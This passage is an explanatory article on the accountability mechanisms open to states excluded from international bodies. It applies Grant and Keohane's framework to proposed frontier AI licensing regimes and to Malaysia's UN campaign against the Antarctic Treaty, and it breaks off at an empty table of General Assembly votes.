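# Accountability mechanisms available to states excluded from an international body

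## What accountability means and the seven mechanisms

International bodies regularly make decisions that affect states with no vote in them. Fifteen governments sit on the United Nations Security Council, and its sanctions bind all 193 UN members. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has named small non-members as tax havens. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would create another exclusive body to license the most capable models, although none exists as of December 2026.

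Political scientists treat what an outside state can do about such decisions as a question of accountability. In everyday speech, the word covers almost any harm to the powerful, from bad press to an air strike. Scholars of international organisations mostly use it more narrowly, and many start from a definition by the American political scientists Ruth Grant of Duke University and Robert Keohane of Princeton.

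### Standards, information and sanctions

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as a relationship in which one actor has the right to judge another's conduct against a set of standards and impose a sanction if it falls short. The actor being judged is the power-wielder, and the actor entitled to judge is the accountability holder. The accountability holder therefore needs information about what the power-wielder did and a means of imposing sanctions. Grant and Keohane regard both as necessary but not sufficient. There must also be "general recognition" that the standards are legitimate, that the power-wielder may properly exercise its power, and that the accountability holder may properly call it to account.

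The phrase "general recognition" is vague about whose recognition counts, which matters for an outside state. If most governments think that a body owes outsiders an explanation, the body's own denial does not obviously settle the matter. A state also does not create an accountability relationship just by announcing that it has a right to judge.

Keohane (2003) used a looser test in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*. It counted a relationship as one of accountability if one actor claims, in normative language, that it ought to have influence over another, and does have that influence. Almost every organisation is accountable to somebody by this test, as Keohane acknowledged. The test would also cover an outside state whose protest changes a body's behaviour. Under the 2005 definition, the same protest counts only if others recognise the state's right to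 make it. The stricter definition is more useful here because the looser one comes close to counting every successful complaint as accountability.

Keohane is also franker in the 2003 article that accountability can exist even when it works badly. The accountability holder may not know what to ask, and the power-wielder may withhold part of the answer. The sanction may change nothing, and imposing it usually hurts the accountability holder too. But the accountability holder must be able to punish the power-wielder. Keohane's example of this ability being absent is Stalin, who was nominally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, but a member who demanded an account from him "would have had a short life expectancy."

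### Coercion, vetoes and bargaining

Many things restrain the powerful without holding them accountable. A clear example is the fall of Slobodan Milosevic, the former president of Serbia, which Grant and Keohane (2004) analyze in a seminar draft of the article. There was substantial evidence that Milosevic had ordered large-scale ethnic cleansing. In 1999 NATO, led by the United States, went to war to drive Serbian forces out of the province of Kosovo. Defeat made Milosevic unpopular at home, and he lost power after fraudulently claiming victory in an election he had lost. The United States then pressed the Serbian government hard to send him to The Hague, where an international court tried him.

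Grant and Keohane find two accountability processes in these events, the election and the trial. They class the war and the American pressure on Serbia as punishment through coercion. The coercion and the accountability were connected, since without the pressure the court might have had no defendant. They still differed, because the judges applied existing standards through a procedure with some claim to general acceptance, while NATO's bombing relied only on superior force.

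Checks and balances fall outside Grant and Keohane's definition of accountability because they operate before a decision takes effect. They prevent overreach by making authoritative decisions depend on the cooperation of actors with different institutional interests. An American president's veto is a check, but impeachment is an accountability mechanism because Congress uses it after the president has acted. Accountability in this sense always comes after the fact, though the prospect of a sanction can deter abuses beforehand.

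Bargaining also limits a power-wielder, which must compromise when it needs someone else's cooperation. Grant and Keohane call this limit a negotiation constraint. States that negotiated tariffs in the nineteenth century constantly constrained one another, but none was accountable to the others because none had taken on a prior obligation against which the others could judge it.

An outside state can win relief by threatening to withhold something, but Grant and Keohane distinguish this kind of bargaining from accountability. They argue that bargaining restrains powerful actors only weakly and has no generally applicable rules behind it. Suppose a body burdens two neighbouring countries equally, but only one has a mineral that the body's members need. That country gets a concession, while its neighbour, with the same grievance, gets nothing. Accountability is supposed to limit power less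 arbitrarily.

Real disputes mix accountability with bargaining. Grant and Keohane's example is the World Trade Organization's halting movement toward limits on farm subsidies in rich countries, which at the time were seven times as large as all official development aid. Developing countries refused to sign trade agreements without concessions on the subsidies, which is a negotiation constraint. Peer and reputational pressure also helped, because rich governments had spent years criticising one another's agricultural protectionism and struggled to answer the developing countries' argument. Crediting a success to accountability therefore requires asking how much bargaining alone would have achieved.

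### Who may judge

Even when standards, information and sanctions are all available, someone must be entitled to use them. Grant and Keohane describe two models that differ on who that is.

In the delegation model, power-wielders answer to those who entrusted them with power. They abuse that trust when they exceed the authority of their office or work against its purposes. In the participation model, power-wielders answer to the people their decisions affect, on the principle that people know their own interests best and care about them most.

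Each model has a strict and a loose form. Under strict delegation, the power-wielder is an agent who should do what the principal wants, and any departure is a failure. Under loose delegation, the power-wielder is a trustee with discretion, who can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it fell within the office's jurisdiction and served the office's purpose. Judges are the usual example, since we do not want them to obey whoever appointed them. Strict participation resembles direct democracy, in which the affected people issue instructions. In the loose, populist form, a leader acts freely and the affected people judge the results.

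The World Bank shows how much the models can differ. Governments created it, fund it and vote on its board roughly in proportion to their financial weight. When Joseph Stiglitz, then its chief economist, severely antagonised the US government, he had to resign, and Grant and Keohane remark that this is as it should be under the delegation model. Yet in 2000 the Bank was also writing about "empowerment" of the poor as a route to accountable public institutions. A bank that answered to poor people would be different from one that answered to the US Treasury Secretary.

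Inside a democracy the conflict mostly disappears, because voters both delegate the power and live with the consequences. International bodies have no equivalent world electorate. A state outside such a body delegated nothing to it, so the delegation model gives that state no claim. The trustee version comes nearest to helping, because a body whose charter commits it to some wider good could betray that purpose by serving only its members, but the members would still be the ones entitled to judge whether it had.

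The participation model gives affected outsiders a claim, but it gives nearly everybody else one too. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. Borders settle who takes part in a national public, but there is no equivalent global public, either in law or in people's sense of belonging. In a survey of 70 countries during the 1990s, only 15 percent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world. Grant and Keohane suggest that "those affected" might in some cases mean those subject to a body's rules. That would include a state whose firms must comply with the rules but exclude one harmed only by a change in prices. Whether even the first kind of state is owed an account is still disputed.

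Standards are relatively easy to find. An international organisation's charter sets out its procedures and usually its purpose, and critics can cite it against the organisation. Treaties and customary law supply further standards. Beyond the law, Grant and Keohane identify norms about human rights, having a voice in decisions, and extreme economic inequality. Campaigners relied on such norms against the sportswear company Nike in the late 1990s. Nike had not necessarily broken any law by using contractors who ran sweatshops, but the campaign still damaged it. Where a standard has no legal form, Grant and Keohane expect peer pressure and reputation to be the main means of enforcing it.

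### The seven mechanisms

Grant and Keohane list seven accountability mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Four rely heavily on delegation, and the other three involve some form of participation, each with different participants.

| Mechanism | Accountability holder | Power-wielder | Cost to the power-wielder | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Subordinate official | Lost career opportunities | Authority of the UN Secretary-General | Delegated |
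| Supervisory | States | Multilateral organisation and its executive head | Restraints on its ability to act; loss of office | Executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Delegated |
| Fiscal | Funding agencies | Funded agency | Budget restrictions | Withholding of UN dues | Delegated |
| Legal | Courts | Individual official or agency | Anything from restricted authority to criminal penalties | International Criminal Court | Delegated |
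| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers | Firm or government | Dearer capital, or none | Capital markets' refusal to finance developing-country governments during world financial crises | Participatory |
| Peer | Peer organisations | Organisations and their leaders | Weaker network ties, and so less support from others | A marine certification body's evaluation of the dispute between Greenpeace and Shell | Participatory |
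| Public reputational | Peers and the diffuse public | Individual or agency | Diffuse harm to reputation, prestige and self-esteem | Effect of unilateral action on US "soft power" | Participatory |

Hierarchical accountability operates inside an organisation. A superior can dismiss a subordinate, narrow their job or cut their pay. The UN Secretary-General has this kind of authority.

In supervisory accountability, one organisation acts as principal over another. "States" in that row of the table means the states that govern the organisation, typically through its board. Sanctions can extend to the organisation's head. Keohane attributes Boutros Boutros-Ghali's failure to win a second term as Secretary-General to the negative views of the United States, which holds a veto over reappointment. Aggrieved groups can also use a supervisor's power indirectly, as environmentalists did in the 1980s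 when they fought World Bank loans for dams through political institutions inside member states.

Parliament used the fiscal mechanism against the English crown in the seventeenth century. It works against international organisations because so many of them depend on government contributions. The Soviet Union refused to pay for UN operations in the Congo in the early 1960s, which led to a crisis over its unpaid dues in 1964 and 1965, and the United States later had its own long dispute over dues. Both were members, and the UN had been relying on their money.

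Legal accountability requires an official or agency to justify their actions under formal rules, before a court or similar body. Courts consider only whether the power-wielder obeyed the law, so they don't overturn a decision for being foolish if it was lawful.

Grant and Keohane insist that the accountability holders in market accountability are particular investors and consumers acting through markets, although the name suggests an impersonal force. Investors may leave a country whose policies they dislike or demand higher interest, and consumers may stop buying. Keohane adds that such people more often leave than ask for explanations, which makes this an unusual form of accountability, with a strong sanction but very little explanation.

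Peer accountability arises when organisations evaluate their counterparts, and those rated poorly find it harder to get others to cooperate. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace campaigned to stop the oil company Shell from disposing of the Brent Spar, an oil installation, in the North Sea. Greenpeace alleged that the installation held 5,000 tons of oil, far more than Shell had estimated. An independent marine certification body later broadly confirmed Shell's figure, and Greenpeace had to admit its error. The power-wielder held to account in this case was Greenpeace, which depends on other organisations, the press and donors continuing to believe it.

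Reputation affects all the other mechanisms, since boards, courts and investors notice it. Grant and Keohane list public reputational accountability separately to cover cases in which damage to reputation is the only sanction available. Keohane gives the example of US Supreme Court justices, who have life tenure and protected salaries but must publish reasons that other lawyers then criticize.

Grant and Keohane warn against applying the classes too rigidly. Legal accountability counts as delegated, for instance, but it gains a participatory element wherever ordinary citizens can sue a powerful organisation. Outsiders who delegated no power to an organisation, and so cannot hold it to account on that basis, may still be able to do so if a court is willing to hear them.

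Keohane's 2003 version of the list had eight mechanisms, including elections, which the later article omits as irrelevant to present global institutions. Keohane applied the eight to the Security Council and set aside elections, financial markets and law, the last because the International Court of Justice does not review whether the Council's acts are constitutional. Some of the others worked poorly. Drawing on research by Charlotte Ku and Harold Jacobson, Keohane noted that in the late 1990s almost two-thirds of the soldiers in operations under UN command came from countries without a seat on the Council. Those countries had no say in the initial mandate or the rules of engagement, and no part in the discussion if the Council changed the mission midway. The Council could hardly do without their troops, yet they had no formal right to question how it used them.

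### Strong constraints, held by the strong

Critics of globalisation often describe international organisations as answerable to nobody. Grant and Keohane disagree, and compare five kinds of power-wielder to show why.

| Power-wielder | Main external mechanisms | Strength of the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral organisations | Supervisory, fiscal, hierarchical, reputational | Strong |
| Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) | Peer, reputational, market | Strong when the NGO is weak, weaker when it is strong |
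| Transgovernmental networks (informal groups of officials from different governments) | Peer | Quite weak; mainly negotiation constraints |
| Firms | Market, reputational | Stronger for consumer brands and media firms than for anonymous firms |
| States | Peer, reputational; supervisory and fiscal only for weak states that accepted supervision in return for support | Varies with power and interdependence; negotiation constraints matter more for relatively powerful states |

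Multilateral organisations rank as the most constrained of the five, but the constraints rated "strong" in the first row are mostly held by particular actors. Grant and Keohane say that the principal lines of accountability run to powerful states, whose policies are often what the critics object to. The states that tightly supervise a body may therefore be adversaries of a state outside it.

Much also depends on which row an exclusive body belongs in. A body with a charter, a secretariat and a budget is closest to the first row. An informal club of regulators is closest to the third, where Grant and Keohane warn that cooperation could easily turn into collusion against outsiders. A body that is a front for one or two great powers belongs in the last row. In 2003 France, Germany and Russia tried to deny legitimacy to the American attack on Iraq, and the United States went ahead. Grant and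 Keohane conclude that a state with large material resources and solid support at home may be largely immune to this sort of sanction, at least where there is no firm consensus on what counts as legitimate conduct.

Their general lesson is that would-be accountability holders need power of their own, and that weak actors, including small and poor countries, lack the capacity to hold powerful ones to account systematically. This leaves room for occasional success. Of the three ingredients, they think information may be the easiest to improve, and transparency is essential to market, peer and reputational pressure. Sanctions remain the weak point because only the powerful can impose them.

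Twenty years of further research have refined this picture but not overturned it. Andonova (2025), in *The scope of accountability of international organisations*, sorts the mechanisms into formal ones, established by an organisation's legal and administrative rules, and informal ones such as competition for resources, media exposure and peer vetting. Only member states and their intergovernmental forums hold supervisory authority under the founding instruments. External audiences rely mainly on informal channels. Andonova marks the formal legal mechanism as "not directly applicable" because of diplomatic immunity. However, the external audiences in this framework are NGOs, private donors, peer organisations and affected populations. A non-member government differs from them because it may have courts, a customs service and a market that the body's members want to sell into.

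Andonova also argues that where power is concentrated, dominant members can either steer an organisation toward their own interests and crowd out everyone else, or use their power to let others in. Powerful shareholders did the latter when they backed the creation of the World Bank's Inspection Panel, which gives people affected by the Bank's projects a formal channel for complaints. Shareholders can also redesign the mechanisms they support. More than three decades after the Panel's creation, the Bank's board approved a merger of the complaint mechanisms for its public-sector and private-sector operations. In *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability system*, the Bank Information Center welcomed the chance for improvement but warned that the merger could weaken existing protections.

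### Answering to outsiders, directly or through a surrogate

Keohane (2002) describes the same divide in simpler terms in *Commentary on the Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations*. An organisation is internally accountable to those who created and sustain it, and externally accountable to those outside it whom its actions affect. Keohane argues that good internal accountability does not guarantee external accountability, since an NGO can satisfy its members, who are usually well-off people in rich countries, while doing little for the people it claims to help. His test for external accountability is whether outsiders can impose costs on insiders.

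Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, applied the distinction between internal and external accountability to the World Bank, which answers internally to its rich shareholders and perhaps ought to answer externally to poor farmers in developing countries as well. On this view, such organisations are accountable, and people who call them unaccountable are objecting to whom they answer to. Keohane offered no satisfying remedy for the gap, because it comes from inequalities of power that no academic formula will remove. He wrote that we could "preach global democracy to the G8 until we were exhausted" and nothing would change.

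It does offer some hope that outsiders can exert pressure through a powerful state's own politics. When foreigners condemn something a democracy has done, the minority at home who already opposed it gain arguments and moral support. Others, who are not moved by the ethical argument, start to worry about the country's standing. A government that cannot influence a body directly may therefore be able to influence the voters and legislators of the states that run it. This requires that those states be democracies and that their publics do not simply unite against foreign criticism.

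Some outsiders may be unable to impose any sanction. *Accountability in an unequal world* (Rubenstein 2007) addresses this problem. On the standard model, holding someone accountable means sanctioning them for unexcused failures, so weaker actors cannot hold stronger ones to account. Because inequality is not about to disappear, Rubenstein proposes a second-best arrangement that can work under inequality and keeps as many of the benefits of standard accountability as possible. In this arrangement, called surrogate accountability, a more powerful third party holds the stronger actor to account on behalf of the weaker one.

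The third party may take on several parts of the process. According to MacDonald (2018), in *Accountability in Global Economic Governance*, surrogates help to shape or endorse the standards, receive information about compliance, and sanction the power-wielder. *Guarding the guards*, an article on human rights violations by international organisations, describes third parties who set the standards, review conduct against them and impose sanctions, some material and some purely normative. NGOs often play this role. For an outside state, the third party could also be a larger government, a sympathetic member of the body, or a court.

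Rubenstein thinks surrogate accountability has some advantages of its own but is usually normatively inferior to standard accountability. MacDonald warns that the surrogate may not answer to the people it acts for. Often they never authorised it, and its interests may differ from theirs. A small state that relies on a great power to punish an exclusive body on its behalf has to expect the great power to stop once it has settled its own grievance.

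## What a frontier AI licensing body would do and whom it would leave out

A licensing body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would decide who may train such a model and who may release it. The several designs researchers have published since 2023 differ on how many governments should have a say, but all rely on the fact that developers need thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make.

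### Why a few governments could run it

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) locates the near-monopolies in the chip supply chain in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. At many steps in making an AI chip, there are only one to three companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of states that restricts nuclear exports, has a harder job because between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on its list.

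*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to make those processors. It adds the caveat that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

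The developers are concentrated too. Scher and colleagues estimated how many researchers work at the top AI companies, and every developer they listed was American or Chinese. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of China's. Scher and colleagues guess that if both countries stopped, the next closest actor would need a couple of years to catch up. Two governments therefore have jurisdiction over most frontier development, and a handful more could cut off everyone else's supply of chips.

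### How the proposals would work

The mildest design leaves licensing to national regulators. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than firms, for meeting common standards. To qualify, a country might have to license three things:

- frontier models that take more than, for example, 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual arithmetic steps in training)
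- firms that train models with large amounts of computing power
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 advanced chips

Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also withhold chips and models from that country.

The organisation would leave punishment to states, as already happens in aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can then ban the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a country must write the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. Enforcement then becomes the default, and avoiding it takes political effort. This version would deprive an outside state of a possible ally, because a sympathetic member that kept trading with it would risk losing its own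 certificate. The arrangement is also fragile, because if one large market left, others might follow.

Belfield's design has two parts. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set safeguards and eventually inspect data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), participants would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not been found compliant with the agency's safeguards. Such chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would not affect ordinary electronics. A country couldn't evade the agreement for long by stockpiling, because each generation of chips goes out of date within months or years.

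Belfield also discusses chips that stop working, or slow down, unless a counterparty keeps sending signed approval. The stated purpose is to disable smuggled chips, but the same feature would let suppliers switch off chips that an outside state had bought legally. That state would therefore still depend on its suppliers after the sale.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty is mostly a ban, but it also licenses smaller training runs. It prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's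 inspectors can refuse. An international secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt activities it considers safe, even above the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, unless the United States or China objects.

The three designs treat non-members as follows.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | A board with extra weight for leading AI states and some voice for others | No voting rule; participating states control the chips | The United States and China, by consensus; the council can expand |
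| How a state joins | It adopts the standards in law and shows that it can enforce them | It commits to the safeguards, tracks its chips and passes an assessment | It becomes a party; the closing articles cover amendment and withdrawal but not entry |
| What non-members lose | Markets for goods that embody their AI; possibly chips and models | Large quantities of the most advanced chips | AI chips, chipmaking equipment and the right to run large AI facilities |
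| Whether they can complain | The governance plan contains no procedure for it | They can comply and seek reassessment | Only parties can raise a dispute |

### Votes without membership, and membership without votes

Trager and colleagues would give powerful states more say because those states might otherwise stay away. Their model is the board of the IAEA, which reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. Seats would change hands as other countries caught up. They also want non-frontier states, technical experts and civil society on the board, and warn that less advanced states will resent exclusion from decisions with global effects. However, they suggest that a small group might have to start the organisation and admit others later. Those later members would join after the standards had been written. Admitting everyone also carries a security risk, since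 a state with a weak AI industry might use the monitoring to learn secrets from the leading countries.

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form the Executive Council, appoint the head of the secretariat, set the budget and pay for it. Other parties could suggest amendments, which the council "is not obligated to adopt", and an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. A country that joined and opened its data centres to inspectors could therefore still be an outside state, with no vote on the rules.

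A state that joins can buy chips and raise a concern about another party, which must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the state that raised the concern, the complaint goes to the Executive Council. The council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block action on any complaint against itself.

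A non-party gets no such procedure, although it would have much more to complain about. By default, it would receive no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and even ordinary advanced chips would need authorisation. It could still rent monitored computing power inside member countries, although Scher and colleagues say members could end that access too. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, any party could respond with sabotage, seizure of its chips or, as a last resort, military strikes. The other parties would agree in advance not to treat a measured strike as aggression. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but the draft gives the attacked country no part in the review.

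Scher and colleagues defend these terms by arguing that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, would endanger everyone, so exempting non-members would defeat the purpose. They also argue that limiting the number of governments needed to change the rules keeps the agreement responsive in a fast-moving field. Belfield argues instead that American export controls restrict the world chip market even without an agreement, and that a conditional agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. Belfield concedes that critics may see the same unfair hierarchy as in the NPT, and expects that large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it.

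These are reasonable arguments for controlling what outsiders build, but weaker ones for refusing to hear an outsider who says that the body has misread the evidence or favoured its members' companies. A hearing would take some time, but the draft treaty already allows days for complaints between parties.

### Where the idea stood in 2026

Several prominent people and companies moved closer to supporting the idea during 2026. In May, OpenAI expressed support for a US-led governance body that would include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting, listed the body's possible tasks as safety benchmarks, information sharing and coordination on high-risk deployments, which fall well short of licensing.

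In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different membership in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He called for governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models after independent testing. Internationally, he wanted a coalition of democracies to coordinate regulation, share chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access. He hoped for universal participation in the longer term.

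Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people regardless of their governments' alliances. He argues that a closed coalition cannot see into some of the places where risks arise and lacks legitimacy among countries that had no part in writing the rules. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits. Ryan admits that rivals struggle to agree on verification, as when talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. He sees this as a reason to start early, and wants a body broader than any one coalition to have the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

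Outsiders have already faced exclusion without an international body. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A licensing body might be better for outsiders than one government acting alone, since it would have a charter and several members who could disagree with one another.

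In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 21 September, OpenAI called on the United States to lead an international effort on technical standards for frontier AI. The standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026).

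On the same day, 22 leaders issued a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to coordinate their standards. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The appeal does not propose giving the institution the power to refuse a licence.

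Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the statement. Neither the United States nor China did, and of the five places that dominate the chip supply chain, only the Netherlands signed. Few of the governments that most publicly want an institution could enforce its decisions. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, and no Latin American country signed, although the statement remained open for others to endorse.

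Ten countries and the European Union agreed in 2024 to form an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Four of the ten also signed the September call, so the two initiatives together include only 26 of the UN's 193 members, while the IAEA had 178 member states when Belfield wrote.

The UN General Assembly has adopted terms for two broader forums, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for a system centred on the UN, while China also promotes its own World AI Cooperation Organization. These forums are more inclusive partly because they don't control access to chips. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) argues that the development and deployment of frontier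 AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### A licensing body to test

The published designs are incomplete on the points where an excluded state would look for help. Testing that state's options requires definite rules, so this section uses a hypothetical body that twelve states create on the following terms.

| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The founding treaty commits the body to protecting all people from catastrophic AI risks |
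| Members | The United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and seven other states; Taiwan applies the rules under a separate agreement, without a vote |
| Entry | The council invites new members unanimously, once they have passed a licensing law and accepted inspections |
| Council | Each member has one vote; decisions need a two-thirds majority, and the United States and China each have a veto |
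| Secretariat | A director-general, whom the council appoints for four years, leads technical staff who review applications, inspect data centres and can pause a training run |
| Funding | Members pay assessed contributions; outside states pay nothing |
| Licence | A developer needs one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another to release it, if it operates in a member state or uses chips from one |
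| Chip supply | Members export AI chips and chipmaking equipment only with the body's permit; fellow members can expect approval, and outside states can expect refusal |
| Complaints | Members can bring disputes to the council; the treaty provides no procedure for outside states |

Including China is a deliberate choice. Belfield thought a group of American allies without China was more likely, and Amodei's coalition would also leave it out. But if China stayed outside, other excluded states could try to buy Chinese chips or ask China to take up their case. With both the United States and China inside, outsiders have no obvious rival supplier or great power to act as a surrogate. A mechanism that worked in this hard case would probably work against a looser body too.

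Taiwan's position in the hypothetical body follows a suggestion by Scher and colleagues, who point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT. Taiwan would have no vote, but it would have leverage because most of the body's power would come from factories on its territory.

In 2024, Belfield described 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model of the same ability would need about a ninth as much computation after two years, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The licensing threshold would have to keep falling to cover such models, and each reduction would bring more outside developers under the rules.

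The purpose clause also has a basis in the draft treaty, which denies non-parties access to AI infrastructure "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Excluded states could then cite the body's charter against it.

### Two grievances

Suppose a developer in an outside state applies for 2,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 and a licence for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On Scher and colleagues' figures for price and speed, the chips would cost about $62 million and the run would take nearly four months. Many governments and a fair number of companies could afford this. The body refuses both requests, citing weak security at the developer's data centre. The refusal grievance arises because the developer's government suspects that the real reason is to protect members' companies from a competitor.

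Now suppose a company in a member state applies to train a much larger model. The secretariat's staff warn that the model could help people make biological weapons, or that its developer might lose control of it. The council grants the licence anyway, because the member's government wants the economic benefits. The risk grievance is that people in outside states would share the danger. Ryan notes that many developing countries have health systems with little spare capacity and weak defences against cyberattacks.

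The refusal grievance is easier to present because it involves a decision made on a known date, an identifiable loser and a simple remedy, which is to issue the permits. It also fits the narrower version of the participation model, because the developer is subject to the body's rules. A state with the risk grievance isn't subject to any rule and is only exposed to the consequences, although these could be far worse than losing a $62 million order.

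An outside state may not know that the licence exists. Under the draft treaty, the secretariat shares everything it learns with the United States and China, but discloses details of its model tests to the public only if its head thinks this may help prevent human extinction. If the hypothetical body were equally secretive, an outside state might learn of a dangerous training run from a leak or from the finished model.

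An outside state that objects to a dangerous training run also has less time to seek a remedy than a developer that has been refused chips. The developer can still use the chips if it wins its challenge a year later, even if it has fallen behind. The state has a few months before the training ends, and there may be no remedy after an accident. Accountability comes after a decision, but the decision here is to grant the licence, so a reviewer could judge it while the training was still under way, provided that someone had the right to request a review.

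The two grievances also lead to opposite demands. A state that has been refused chips wants the body to be more permissive, while a state worried about a member's model wants it to be stricter. One government could consistently hold both views, but a coalition of outside states might struggle to agree on what to demand. The states refused chips will tend to be those rich enough to have a developer, while nearly every outside state, including those with the least bargaining power, would share the worry about members' models.

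## Malaysia's campaign against the Antarctic Treaty

In the hypothetical licensing body, the two countries with the leading AI developers would hold vetoes. The Antarctic Treaty also ties power to an expensive capability. Any UN member may join, but a country that joins gets a vote only while it does substantial scientific research in Antarctica. Malaysia, which had no Antarctic programme, began attacking this arrangement at the United Nations in 1982. It joined the treaty in 2011 without gaining a vote.

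### How research buys a vote

Twelve governments signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which took effect in June 1961. Seven of them claimed territory in Antarctica, and some claims overlapped. The treaty set the claims aside, banned military activity and protected the freedom to do research. In *Fifty years on*, Peter Beck quotes John Heap, a British official who thought the governments gained little from the treaty but each had something to lose without it.

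The twelve original members have a permanent vote. A later member can vote only while it conducts "substantial research activity" in Antarctica. The treaty gives a scientific station and an expedition as examples but sets no minimum, so the existing voting members decide whether a newcomer has done enough. They have held special meetings to decide this since 1977, according to *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System*, a chapter of the treaty's handbook.

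A vote is valuable because a measure takes effect only once every voting member entitled to attend the meeting has approved it. Only voting members may send inspectors to other countries' bases. Originally, members without a vote could not attend the regular meetings. The treaty's dispute clause covers only members, and a case reaches the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agrees, so Malaysia, then a non-member, could not use the treaty to bring a case to court.

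Malaysia could have joined at any time, but it would have taken on obligations without a say in decisions. Exclusion also began to matter more in June 1982, when the voting members opened negotiations on rules for mining. Those rules could have decided who would profit from Antarctica's minerals before most governments could take part in the discussion.

### The "Question of Antarctica" at the UN

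Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, challenged the Antarctic Treaty in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 1982. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) traces the campaign to both domestic politics and foreign policy, with Mahathir personally involved throughout. A speaker in a 1983 General Assembly debate recalled that India had asked the Assembly to discuss Antarctica in 1956 and 1958 without success. Malaysia got the "Question of Antarctica" onto the agenda in 1983.

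Malaysia began cautiously, without claiming that Antarctica was "the common heritage of mankind", a phrase governments had applied to the ocean, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*. It later made that claim with the support of most developing countries, according to *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em*, a student report by Chiang, Ferrar and colleagues (2012) on how Malaysia came to join the treaty. Critics wanted a more inclusive system to replace what they called a self-appointed club.

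At first the two sides agreed on wording. The Assembly adopted *Question of Antarctica* (1983) without a vote on 15 December 1983 and kept to consensus the next year. Consensus broke down in 1985. In *Antarctica at the United Nations, 1985*, Beck describes three resolutions that passed by large majorities. They called for a fuller UN study of Antarctica, information about the minerals talks, and the exclusion of South Africa, an original member of the treaty, because of apartheid. In 1986 the Assembly went further and asked for a moratorium on the minerals talks, according to *The United Nations and Antarctica 1986* (1987).

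The main votes whose subject and full count are clear come from the UN General Assembly's *Question of Antarctica* resolutions of 1985, 1988 and 1989, and from *No consensus on Antarctica*, an account of the 1987 session.

| Date | Demand | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
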